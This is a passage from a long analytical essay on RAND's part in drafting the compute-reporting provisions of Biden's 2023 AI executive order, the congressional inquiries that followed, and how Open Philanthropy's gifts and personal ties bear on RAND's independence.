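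The order set interim reporting thresholds, which Commerce could later replace with its own technical criteria. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data center, linked by fast connections, that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

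A cluster at that limit would reach the main threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for days, and at a third of that speed the same training would take about five weeks. The limit therefore covers machines that could train a reportable model in weeks, and the government would learn of such a machine before its owner used it to train anything.

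The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the main one. At full speed, a cluster at the reporting limit would pass it in 17 minutes, and a thousand H100 chips in about 28 hours. Models of genetic and protein sequences are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold would probably have missed them. The lower threshold also meant that section 4.2 could apply to a university laboratory or a small biotechnology company, while the main threshold affected only the richest developers.

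The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers check the identity of foreign customers. These rules would address the gap in the chip export controls that lets a company rent computing power it may not buy.

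### The press reports and the safety institute

Much of what is publicly known about RAND's role comes from a December 2023 Politico article, which Cruz cited in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged a few days before the order was signed that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico then reported that RAND's "senior information scientist", the job title Alstott had given when he testified, and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

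That same week, on December 14, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST, which was setting up an AI Safety Institute that would be able to pay outside organizations for research. The members, led by the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, complained that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential" and have not faced criticism from subject experts, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). They warned against paying for research with invalid methods or research that companies would keep secret, and asked for a briefing on how NIST would choose recipients. The Office of Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) presents the letter as a bipartisan request for care with research money.

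The letter did not mention RAND. Unnamed sources told a reporter that RAND was one of two organizations NIST intended to fund, according to an unsigned copy of the press report titled *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. RAND did not respond to the reporter. The committee neither confirmed nor denied RAND's involvement, and NIST said it was exploring a competitive process, according to another copy, Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*, a repost of a VentureBeat article from early 2024, goes further and describes the lawmakers themselves as objecting to a partnership with RAND, which they had not done in the letter.

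It is unclear whether NIST ever made such an award. If it planned one, it could easily have defended choosing RAND on merit, since RAND was among the few organizations that had run a controlled test of AI and biological attacks. The concern is that RAND staff helped write an order that gave NIST a great deal of new work on AI testing, and NIST may then have considered paying RAND to do some of it without inviting competitors. An open competition would have removed most of this concern, and the lawmakers' request was reasonable whoever the candidates were.

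### Cruz's letter and RAND's answer

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already given four agencies until July 15, 2024, to hand over records on the staff and fellows they had hired to carry out the order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024). On September 13, he wrote to RAND and gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's role, name everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised officials about it, and list federal grants and contracts related to AI or misinformation. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

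One of his two accusations in the letter was that section 4 was a plan to control speech, and that RAND had earlier helped the administration censor social media. The section's reporting rules don't control speech. They concern training, security and dangerous capabilities. The closest the section comes to speech is an instruction to study ways to label and detect AI-generated content, and to prevent AI from producing images of child sexual abuse.

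The other accusation was that the order protected established AI companies, with which RAND had personal and financial connections. Some of the connections are real, including Matheny's seat on a trust that oversees Anthropic. But a rule that starts at 10^26 operations applies first to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and not to most of their smaller competitors. It could still have favored the established companies later, once startups reached the threshold and had to meet the same requirements with fewer staff. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but no AI company owns or runs the charity.

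RAND does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. The closest it came to a public answer was in 2025, in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*. A spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with what Cruz says Matheny acknowledged, since Matheny could have known about his staff's work without taking part. Neither this statement nor the earlier one, as Cruz reports it, denies that staff wrote draft text.

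### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony. Anyone can check this against the two texts.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order contained |
|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large clusters, for example with more than 10,000 advanced chips, must report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters, but only above a much higher limit. No security standard for clusters. Identity checks only for foreign customers of cloud services, under rules still to be proposed |
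| 2. Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them from theft and leaks | The same threshold. Developers describe their security to the government, with no minimum standard |
| 3. Independent assessors test frontier models before, during and after training, and unsafe models can be held back | Developers report their own test results. No independent assessor for each model and no power to hold one back |
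| 4. A safe harbor lets companies and agencies share safety problems | None in the provisions on testing, reporting, critical infrastructure or biological threats |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must check who their customers are | A framework to encourage sellers to screen customers |
| 6. Sellers must screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework, with no set length. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy from sellers that follow it |

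Five of the six subjects appear in the order. The exception is a safe harbor for companies that admit a fault. The White House did create an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure, but the board does not give companies that protection. Cruz's claim is therefore wrong about the safe harbor and overstated about most of the rest. The order comes closest to Alstott on gene synthesis, where Biden used research funding to put pressure on buyers instead of requiring every seller to screen.

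The order differed most from Alstott's proposal on testing. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which cannot go ahead without approval. Under the order, companies tested their own models and sent in the results. Biden also told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating models, and the Department of Homeland Security to report on AI's potential to help make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with recommendations for regulation. These steps might have led to something like Alstott's system, but the order itself fell well short of it.

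The cluster limits also differ, by about a factor of ten. Alstott's cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 10^19 operations a second, while the order's limit of 10^20 corresponds to about 101,000 H100s. At full speed, the smaller cluster could train a model past 10^26 operations in about four months. Under the order, its owner would not have had to report the cluster, but the developer would still have had to report the model.

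The testimony and the order both use the figure 10^26, which is the best evidence in these texts that the same people or discussions lay behind them. It doesn't show who took the figure from whom. The order was probably well advanced by September 19, and Alstott may have been presenting ideas that officials were already considering, perhaps because RAND had suggested them. Some of the ideas were also circulating more widely. Before Alstott spoke, Romney said at the hearing that he had heard proposals to have experts test new models before release and to track where powerful chips go. The order's biological threshold and cluster limit are not in the testimony. The drafts RAND sent to the White House would settle much of this, but neither side appears to have released them.

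### Ordinary assistance or influence?

The White House has a small staff and often needs outside expertise. Officials may ask experts for comments or suggested wording, and the government can also borrow people. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and think tanks temporarily lend staff to agencies and typically keep paying them, and the government may reimburse the cost. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives an example from Matheny's time in the White House. He brought in Ben Buchanan from his old center at Georgetown to work on AI policy, and the government reimbursed the university for Buchanan's salary every month. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

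Officials control the final wording of an executive order, no matter who suggests it. Before a president signs an order, the White House budget office normally circulates the draft among agencies, and the Justice Department checks that it is lawful.

On this view, RAND was doing its usual work. Federal agencies have paid it for advice since the 1940s, and RAND says its researchers were answering requests. Alstott had worked in the two White House offices most concerned with technology and security, so he was an obvious person to ask. He had given senators his views in public, under oath, before Biden signed the order. The comparison of the texts also supports this account. If RAND had controlled section 4, the order would probably have included independent assessment and a lower cluster limit.

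RAND's role in drafting the order can be seen as influence because whoever writes the first version decides which questions later versions answer. An official with little time may revise a draft without asking whether a threshold based on computing power is the right approach. Federal agencies usually have to publish proposed regulations and accept public comments, but a president can sign an order without doing so. Companies and critics therefore had no way to see RAND's suggestions and respond before they took effect. RAND also says it does not advocate for specific policies, which is hard to reconcile with supplying the text of a rule, even if officials asked for it.

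Critics also cite a 2017 speech to effective altruists, quoted by Fox News, in which Matheny said there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions" that they should be picking, and that even fairly junior jobs carried great influence. He added that they could also influence the government through contractors and think tanks. An unnamed former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since put this plan into practice. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. Telling people to take government jobs is ordinary and lawful, but the speech shows that he had thought about how a small group could affect policy.

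None of this evidence shows that donors steered the order. RAND staff's advice on the order is documented, and Politico reported that they wrote drafts. Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND's work on AI risk is also documented, and came to about $16 million in 2023 by Cruz's count. Cruz offers no evidence in his letter that a donor saw a draft, asked for a provision or made a gift conditional on one. He infers donor influence from the gifts, the personal ties and the similarity between the order and the donors' concerns. Matheny was concerned about catastrophic risks long before the gifts, so it is more likely that the donors chose RAND because they agreed with him than that he changed his views to suit them.

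But donors can have an effect without giving instructions. The Washington Examiner notes that they often support people who already share their views, and some critics argue that this makes wealthy donors' preferences more prominent in policy debates. RAND had a team ready when the White House wanted help with section 4, partly because gifts had paid for much of its frontier AI program. People who thought the order should concentrate on something else, such as discrimination or open publication of models, could also make their case, but perhaps with fewer specialists to draft clauses on request. This is a kind of influence, but banning outside advice would deprive the White House of expertise it needs. It would be better to disclose which organizations supplied text and who paid for their time.

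### Repeal and what came after

Trump repealed the order hours after he took office in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). His administration said the order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, telling officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The reporting duty ended with Biden's order because it rested on a president's instruction. In April 2024 two RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order and advised Congress to consider more permanent laws. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter as further evidence against RAND.

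The Trump administration changed direction in 2026. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, attributed the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities very quickly. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it evaluate some models before deployment, according to Fortune (2026). On June 2 Trump signed an order inviting companies to show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release. Nelson said in KIOS's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026) that an earlier version had set the period at 90 days, that the order was entirely voluntary, and that the public would not see the test results.

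Biden's order required companies to give the government information but not the model itself, whereas under Trump's they can provide the model voluntarily. Trump's order is closer to what Alstott wanted in that officials can examine a model before its public release. But it doesn't make that review mandatory or let officials delay a release, the features that made his proposal resemble the review of rocket launches. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, was mostly favorable. It noted that early access gives the government time to protect its own systems, though deBlanc-Knowles listed the voluntary design among the obstacles. The think tank Third Way (2026) objected to using orders at all, because presidents had built up and torn down the rules for frontier AI several times since 2023.

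No federal statute appears to have replaced section 4.2. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses section 4.2's threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers. Those developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, but they don't have to report planned training runs, which section 4.2 had required.

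## Philanthropic money and RAND's independence

In his letter to Matheny, Cruz counted $16 million in gifts from Open Philanthropy to RAND in 2023, but that figure is too low because it leaves out a large gift for biosecurity. The terms of the gifts matter as much as their size, because RAND's president could spend most of the money as he chose.

### Eight gifts from one donor

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and both organizations publish their gifts. The first large gift to RAND came nine months after Matheny took over. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, it was $5.5 million for a technology policy training program and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a larger gift that October. Good Ventures'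 *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* give the dates of two smaller gifts. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a third-party copy of the donor's records, lists the latest known gift.

| Date | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training program in technology policy; research fund on emerging technology and security |
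| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same program and fund, RAND's graduate school, and a new center for research on China |
| Probably 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity research, and training people for the field |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
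| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, the project with METR to test AI models |

The eight gifts add up to $56 million. Good Ventures records the $14 million under biosecurity. Open Philanthropy made the other gifts, $42 million in all, under its program on risks from advanced AI, although some of that money went to the graduate school and to research on China.

All eight predate November 2025, when Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. RAND uses the new name in its fiscal 2025 donor list, where it thanks National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages money for other donors, for an unrestricted gift "as recommended by Coefficient Giving". RAND doesn't give the amount, and the gift may be one of the eight.

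American foundations report their grants to the tax authorities, so the list can be checked. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a profile compiled from these filings, shows that Good Ventures paid RAND $39.3 million in nine grants during 2023 and 2024. Four of the nine exactly match gifts in the table. Payments of $10 million in 2023 and $2 million in 2024 could be installments of the biosecurity gift. If so, Good Ventures gave RAND $26.7 million in 2023, and Cruz counted only the part meant for AI and emerging technology.

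Three smaller payments, totaling $3.8 million, match nothing in the table, and none of the nine payments matches the $6 million gift to TASP. Good Ventures may have split that gift, or the money may have come through another charity. The filings are therefore better evidence for the overall scale of the giving than for each entry in the table.

They also show how much the donor stands out. Grantable counts $50 million in grants to RAND from 39 organizations between 2020 and 2024, and Good Ventures gave 79% of it, all after Matheny arrived. (These filings don't cover government contracts or gifts that individuals make directly.)

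### Money at the president's discretion

Open Philanthropy says, in these or similar words, that Matheny could spend seven of the eight gifts "at his discretion." RAND did not owe the donor a particular study in return. Matheny decided how to divide the money, and the donor then published his decisions. Good Ventures labeled all nine payments "general support" in its tax filings.

An older grant was for a single report. In 2014 Vermont needed a study of the consequences of legalizing marijuana but had found only $20,000 for it. RAND's Beau Kilmer thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. The donor knew the question, the lead researcher and the deadline, considered whether a cheaper team could do the work, and remarked that RAND's rates seemed fairly high. It could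 also compare the finished report with what was promised, whereas a donor who gives $10.5 million to a president relies on his judgment.

Open Philanthropy explained its April 2024 gift to RAND by saying that it had "been impressed with Matheny's past work on technology and security" and that RAND could use the money to great effect. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, recommended the gift. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Matheny's former center at Georgetown, according to the Washington Examiner.

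Discretion over how to spend the gifts gives RAND some protection, because a donor who does not choose the studies can't easily steer them. But Matheny knew which program the gifts came from and could guess what the donor hoped to see. He also had reason to expect more gifts if the donor was pleased, and RAND did receive more. The Canary gift is more restricted because it pays for one named project, but that project has a published goal that anyone can hold RAND to.

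Discretion over these gifts also gives Matheny unusual power inside RAND. Federal clients pay for the studies they want, but he could use the gifts to start a research center. His outside commitments therefore matter more than an ordinary researcher's.

### How much of RAND's money this is

RAND reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025. The six revenue lines for federal agencies total $334.2 million, or 71%. Contributions brought in $59.2 million and foundations $32.2 million, together 19%. The rest came mostly from state, local and foreign governments, other nonprofits and universities. Companies paid $2.9 million, less than 1%.

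These lines don't show how much RAND spends on AI. Some federal agencies buy studies of AI, and many of the foundations pay for work on health or schools. The totals also exclude money RAND passes to subcontractors and money it spends on research it initiates.

The eight gifts came to roughly $23 million a year between April 2023 and September 2025, about 5% of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025 and a quarter of its income from contributions and foundations. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, RAND would feel the loss but carry on. The frontier AI program would be hurt far more. RAND says that donors support much of the research at CAST, and the center would probably have to shrink or look for federal contracts, whose sponsors would choose more of its subjects.

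### Other donors with an interest in AI

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype cofounder who has long funded work on the dangers of AI, gave TASP $1 million in 2025, plus $22,000 in matching funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. The gift was for the center's general support, and RAND lists him among donors who gave for a specific purpose. It lists Longview, which advises wealthy people on giving, among donors who gave without restrictions.

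The tax filings also list some smaller gifts from 2024. High Tide Foundation gave $333,334 for Canary. Founders Pledge, a group of entrepreneurs who promise to give away part of their wealth, gave $1 million for RAND's "charitable activities", and the Waking Up Foundation gave $250,000 for general policy research. Neither of the last two gifts was described as being for AI, so counting them as AI money would be a guess.

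Canary's largest known support came from the Audacious Project. About $21 million of it remains after METR's share, presumably for RAND's half of the work. Open Philanthropy's $10 million may be part of that $21 million or separate from it.

RAND's list of donors doesn't show who advised some of the gifts. It names Fidelity Charitable, Vanguard Charitable, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and DAFgiving360, which hold accounts for other people and make gifts on their advice. RAND may know who advised each gift. It names the adviser for Coefficient Giving's money, and could ask the others for permission to do the same.

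The list of clients that paid RAND at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025 is more reassuring about AI companies. Microsoft's Dutch business is the only developer of frontier models on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models RAND and METR have tested, are absent. Any influence AI companies have over RAND would have to come mainly through people and through donors who own shares.

### Ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

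Critics most often mention Matheny's tie to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, where he was a trustee. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its members elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny as one of five initial trustees, whom the board had chosen after a year-long search, and said that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees were to be "financially disinterested", so Matheny did not stand to gain from Anthropic's success, but his duty to the trust still created a conflict of loyalty. Trustees had to see that Anthropic balanced its shareholders' interests with the public's, and Matheny was also running an organization that advised the government on rules for Anthropic.

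In September 2024, Cruz in effect described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had stepped down nine months earlier, in December 2023. He left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The correction doesn't help RAND very much, because Matheny was a trustee while his staff were helping the White House with reporting rules that would apply to Anthropic. Anthropic announced the trustees on September 19, 2023, the day Alstott testified to the Senate, and Biden signed the executive order six weeks later. There is no sign that Matheny used the position to shape the order, but it would have been better to decline the seat or resign before the order was drafted.

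The title of the LessWrong post raises a fair doubt about how much power he had. Anthropic said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent, and the trust's right to elect directors was being phased in.

In the letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz lists two more ties. Matheny, RAND's president, sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funds and which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Open Philanthropy therefore funded RAND, Horizon, and, indirectly, some of the people Horizon sent to RAND. This arrangement can narrow the range of people who get policy jobs even if nobody in it behaves badly.

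The other tie is Tasha McCauley, an adjunct senior management scientist at RAND who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023. This is the weakest example because adjuncts are not regular staff, and McCauley lost her board seat after she and other directors tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2024 she argued publicly that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Any influence she had at RAND seems unlikely to have favored OpenAI.

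Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a more serious matter. The Washington Examiner reports that he was a major investor in the company's $124 million funding round in early 2021. (Tallinn led the same round.) Moskovitz was also Open Philanthropy's main funder, so he could gain personally from policies that helped Anthropic during the years when Open Philanthropy made its first gifts for RAND's AI work. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally from the shares, but the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so some of the conflict remains.

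### Could the money choose the questions?

Donors could bias RAND's research by affecting which questions it studies, who works on them, or what the researchers conclude. People who attack or defend RAND often treat these as the same thing, although the evidence for each is quite different.

Philanthropic money has plainly influenced which questions RAND studies, and RAND hardly denies it. Gifts paid for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which no agency had asked for. Mirror biology is on CAST's list because donors can pay for research on a danger that doesn't exist yet. None of the center's eight research areas is devoted to discrimination by AI systems, privacy or workers' rights, which some critics of Open Philanthropy care about. Fortune (2023) summarized a Politico investigation that quoted people who feared Open Philanthropy's network would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from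 rules that would restrict technology companies now.

The gifts turned RAND's small existing interest into a large program. Geist and Lohn studied AI and nuclear war in 2018 with RAND's own money, and Matheny was writing about human extinction in 2007. The expansion still matters, because a lawmaker who asks RAND about AI in 2026 will find far more on stolen model weights than on biased hiring software. That choice of subjects is misleading only if readers take it as a ranking of what matters most.

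### Could the money choose the people?

Open Philanthropy has said that Matheny's record is one reason for its gifts to RAND. Four of the gifts also paid for a training program for people early in their careers. RAND advertised its fellowship on an effective altruist website, whose readers are more likely than most people to share Open Philanthropy's worries about AI.

Researchers in RAND's program disagree on many points, which suggests that donors have not imposed a single message. Vermeer's team played down the risk of extinction, and Frelinger and Mueller reject the idea of a permanent winner, while Chorev and Predd want the government to plan for the worst.

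But nearly all of them assume that advanced AI is one of the most important security problems of the coming decades. Researchers who think AGI is a distraction or a sales pitch are much harder to find in the program. The House Science Committee's complaint about self-referential research applies here, because colleagues can argue vigorously about how to handle a danger without asking whether it deserves the attention.

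This effect is harder to measure than the effect on the choice of questions, because nobody can read the papers that different researchers would have written. In his letter, Cruz asked RAND to name everyone who had been paid by another organization for work at RAND since January 2021. That was one of his better requests, because the answer would have shown how many of RAND's AI researchers had their salaries paid by a donor.

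### Could the money change the findings?

The best test of RAND's independence is a study whose result a donor would not have wanted. Open Philanthropy gives to RAND partly because it fears that AI will help people make biological weapons. In January 2024, Mouton and colleagues reported that chatbots had made no measurable difference to plans for a biological attack. RAND published their study as a full research report, but published Brent and McKelvey's alarming paper only as an expert insights paper.

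How much this proves depends partly on who paid for the experiment. RAND's list of funders doesn't show which gifts paid for which studies, and Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its gifts don't mention the experiment. Even if RAND used other funds, Open Philanthropy had given it at least $16 million for work on AI and emerging technology by January 2024. Anyone at RAND who wanted to please the donor therefore had a reason to bury or soften the result, but RAND published it without softening it.

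The null result was unwelcome on Cruz's theory too, which is that fear of AI helps established companies by producing rules that keep out newcomers. A donor who simply wanted Anthropic's shares to rise, though, might have been glad to read that chatbots were harmless. *Securing AI Model Weights* also fits badly with the idea of a program run for AI companies, since Nevo and colleagues told those companies that they hadn't fully adopted eight urgent security measures, several of them expensive.

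There is no good evidence that donors have changed RAND's findings, and some evidence that they haven't, but two cases can't rule out donor influence. Outsiders wouldn't know about a study that RAND never finished, and they can't compare published versions with earlier drafts.

Funding can influence emphasis more easily than findings. RAND's interim biological report and Alstott's Senate testimony, which both came before the null result, leaned toward alarm. No donor had to ask for this, since people who study a danger full-time tend to describe it vividly, and a program that depends on donors who fear the same danger has little reason to correct them.

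### RAND's safeguards

RAND says that its research is "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias", whoever funds it. No research organization can guarantee that, so RAND's conflict-of-interest checks, disclosure rules and peer review are more useful than the promise. RAND and METR make a similar claim for Canary, saying that they keep their research independent of political and commercial pressure.

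Checking each project for conflicts of interest works best when a single researcher has the conflict, such as shares in a company under study. It works poorly when RAND's president has a role at an AI company and also distributes the gifts that pay for AI research. The trustees who appoint the president are better placed to judge that conflict. Matheny's resignation from Anthropic's trust suggests that he came to see the problem himself.

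RAND names the donors who gave at least $100,000 but not how much each gave, so its list puts Coefficient Giving beside donors who may have given a small fraction as much. Coefficient Giving provides better information, publishing the amount and stated use of each gift and the name of the employee who recommended it. Its gifts to RAND are therefore poorly described by "covertly", the word Fortune used in 2023 for the influence in Washington of the donor, then called Open Philanthropy. RAND could fix the disclosure problem cheaply by publishing the amounts. It could also let a committee, rather than the president alone, divide large discretionary gifts.

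### The critics

Critics of this money have opposing concerns. Cruz and other conservatives argue that donors with stakes in AI companies are buying regulation that protects those companies from competitors. In letters to federal agencies in 2024, Cruz wrote that AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside". Other critics fear that talk of distant catastrophes protects the same companies from regulation. Both groups could be partly right about different rules, but they can't both be right about the program as a whole. The bipartisan letter from the House Science Committee is more persuasive because it criticized methods and did not depend on guessing anyone's motives.

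The attacks continued after Biden left office. In 2025 Fox News said Matheny had carried the ideals of effective altruism into the White House. It noted that the executive order shared many of the movement's goals, such as the idea that using AI for good means reducing its risks. This is a weak argument, because almost everyone who has written an AI policy, including AI companies, would agree with that idea.

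The Washington Examiner's April 2026 article on Matheny's hiring of Buchanan has better evidence. It used government documents and connected the two men's former center at Georgetown, the donor, and the donor's investment in Anthropic. The newspaper also cautioned that the men's ties to the center did not mean its donors dictated their opinions.

Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* makes a different criticism. Its writer, who distrusts much of the alarm about AI and was wondering whom to believe instead, focused on RAND's oldest clients, describing RAND as always closely tied to the government and the "military-intelligence-industrial complex".

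### Government clients compared

He has a point, because the agencies pay far more than the donors. Defense, homeland security and other national security agencies supplied $243.2 million in fiscal 2025, slightly over half of RAND's revenue. That single year's funding was more than four times the combined value of Open Philanthropy's eight gifts.

These clients also control the research questions more tightly. In the 2019 study of the Pentagon's AI, congressional aides narrowed the subject and the JAIC excluded ethics, whereas Matheny could spend most of Open Philanthropy's money on any subject he thought important. Another example is a contract that Cruz cites for a different purpose. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security hired RAND, without competition, to develop a research agenda on false and misleading information "to support counter-MDM programming" (MDM stands for misinformation,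 disinformation and malinformation). The department had decided to counter such information before the research began, so RAND could advise it on how to do so but had little opportunity to question that decision.

RAND's record of independent findings is mixed with government clients but not with donors, as far as the public can see. Its study of the Pentagon's AI harshly criticized the department, which took some independence. But the study also recommended more power for the office that had paid for it, and RAND has not released the part on spending. Readers can at least check donor-funded reports in full.

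One advantage of government money is that agencies answer to Congress and to voters, who can vote out a government whose priorities they dislike. After a public outcry in 2022, the Biden administration froze millions of dollars for research on misinformation. Public pressure is crude and can end good research along with bad, but voters have no similar power over Moskovitz or Tallinn.

RAND usually defends its independence by saying that it has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, so no single one can dominate it. This protects researchers when funders disagree, because a researcher who annoys one can look to another, but it doesn't help when the big funders want the same thing. For several years, they had reasons to agree on controls on advanced chips. The Biden administration imposed the controls, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them, and donors who feared AI had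 their own reasons to want some control over compute. Most of RAND's research on the subject asked how to make the controls work better. Sytsma's model, in which controls only buy time, shows that RAND researchers could reach conclusions less favorable to them. But a study that began by asking whether the controls were a mistake would have had few obvious sponsors.
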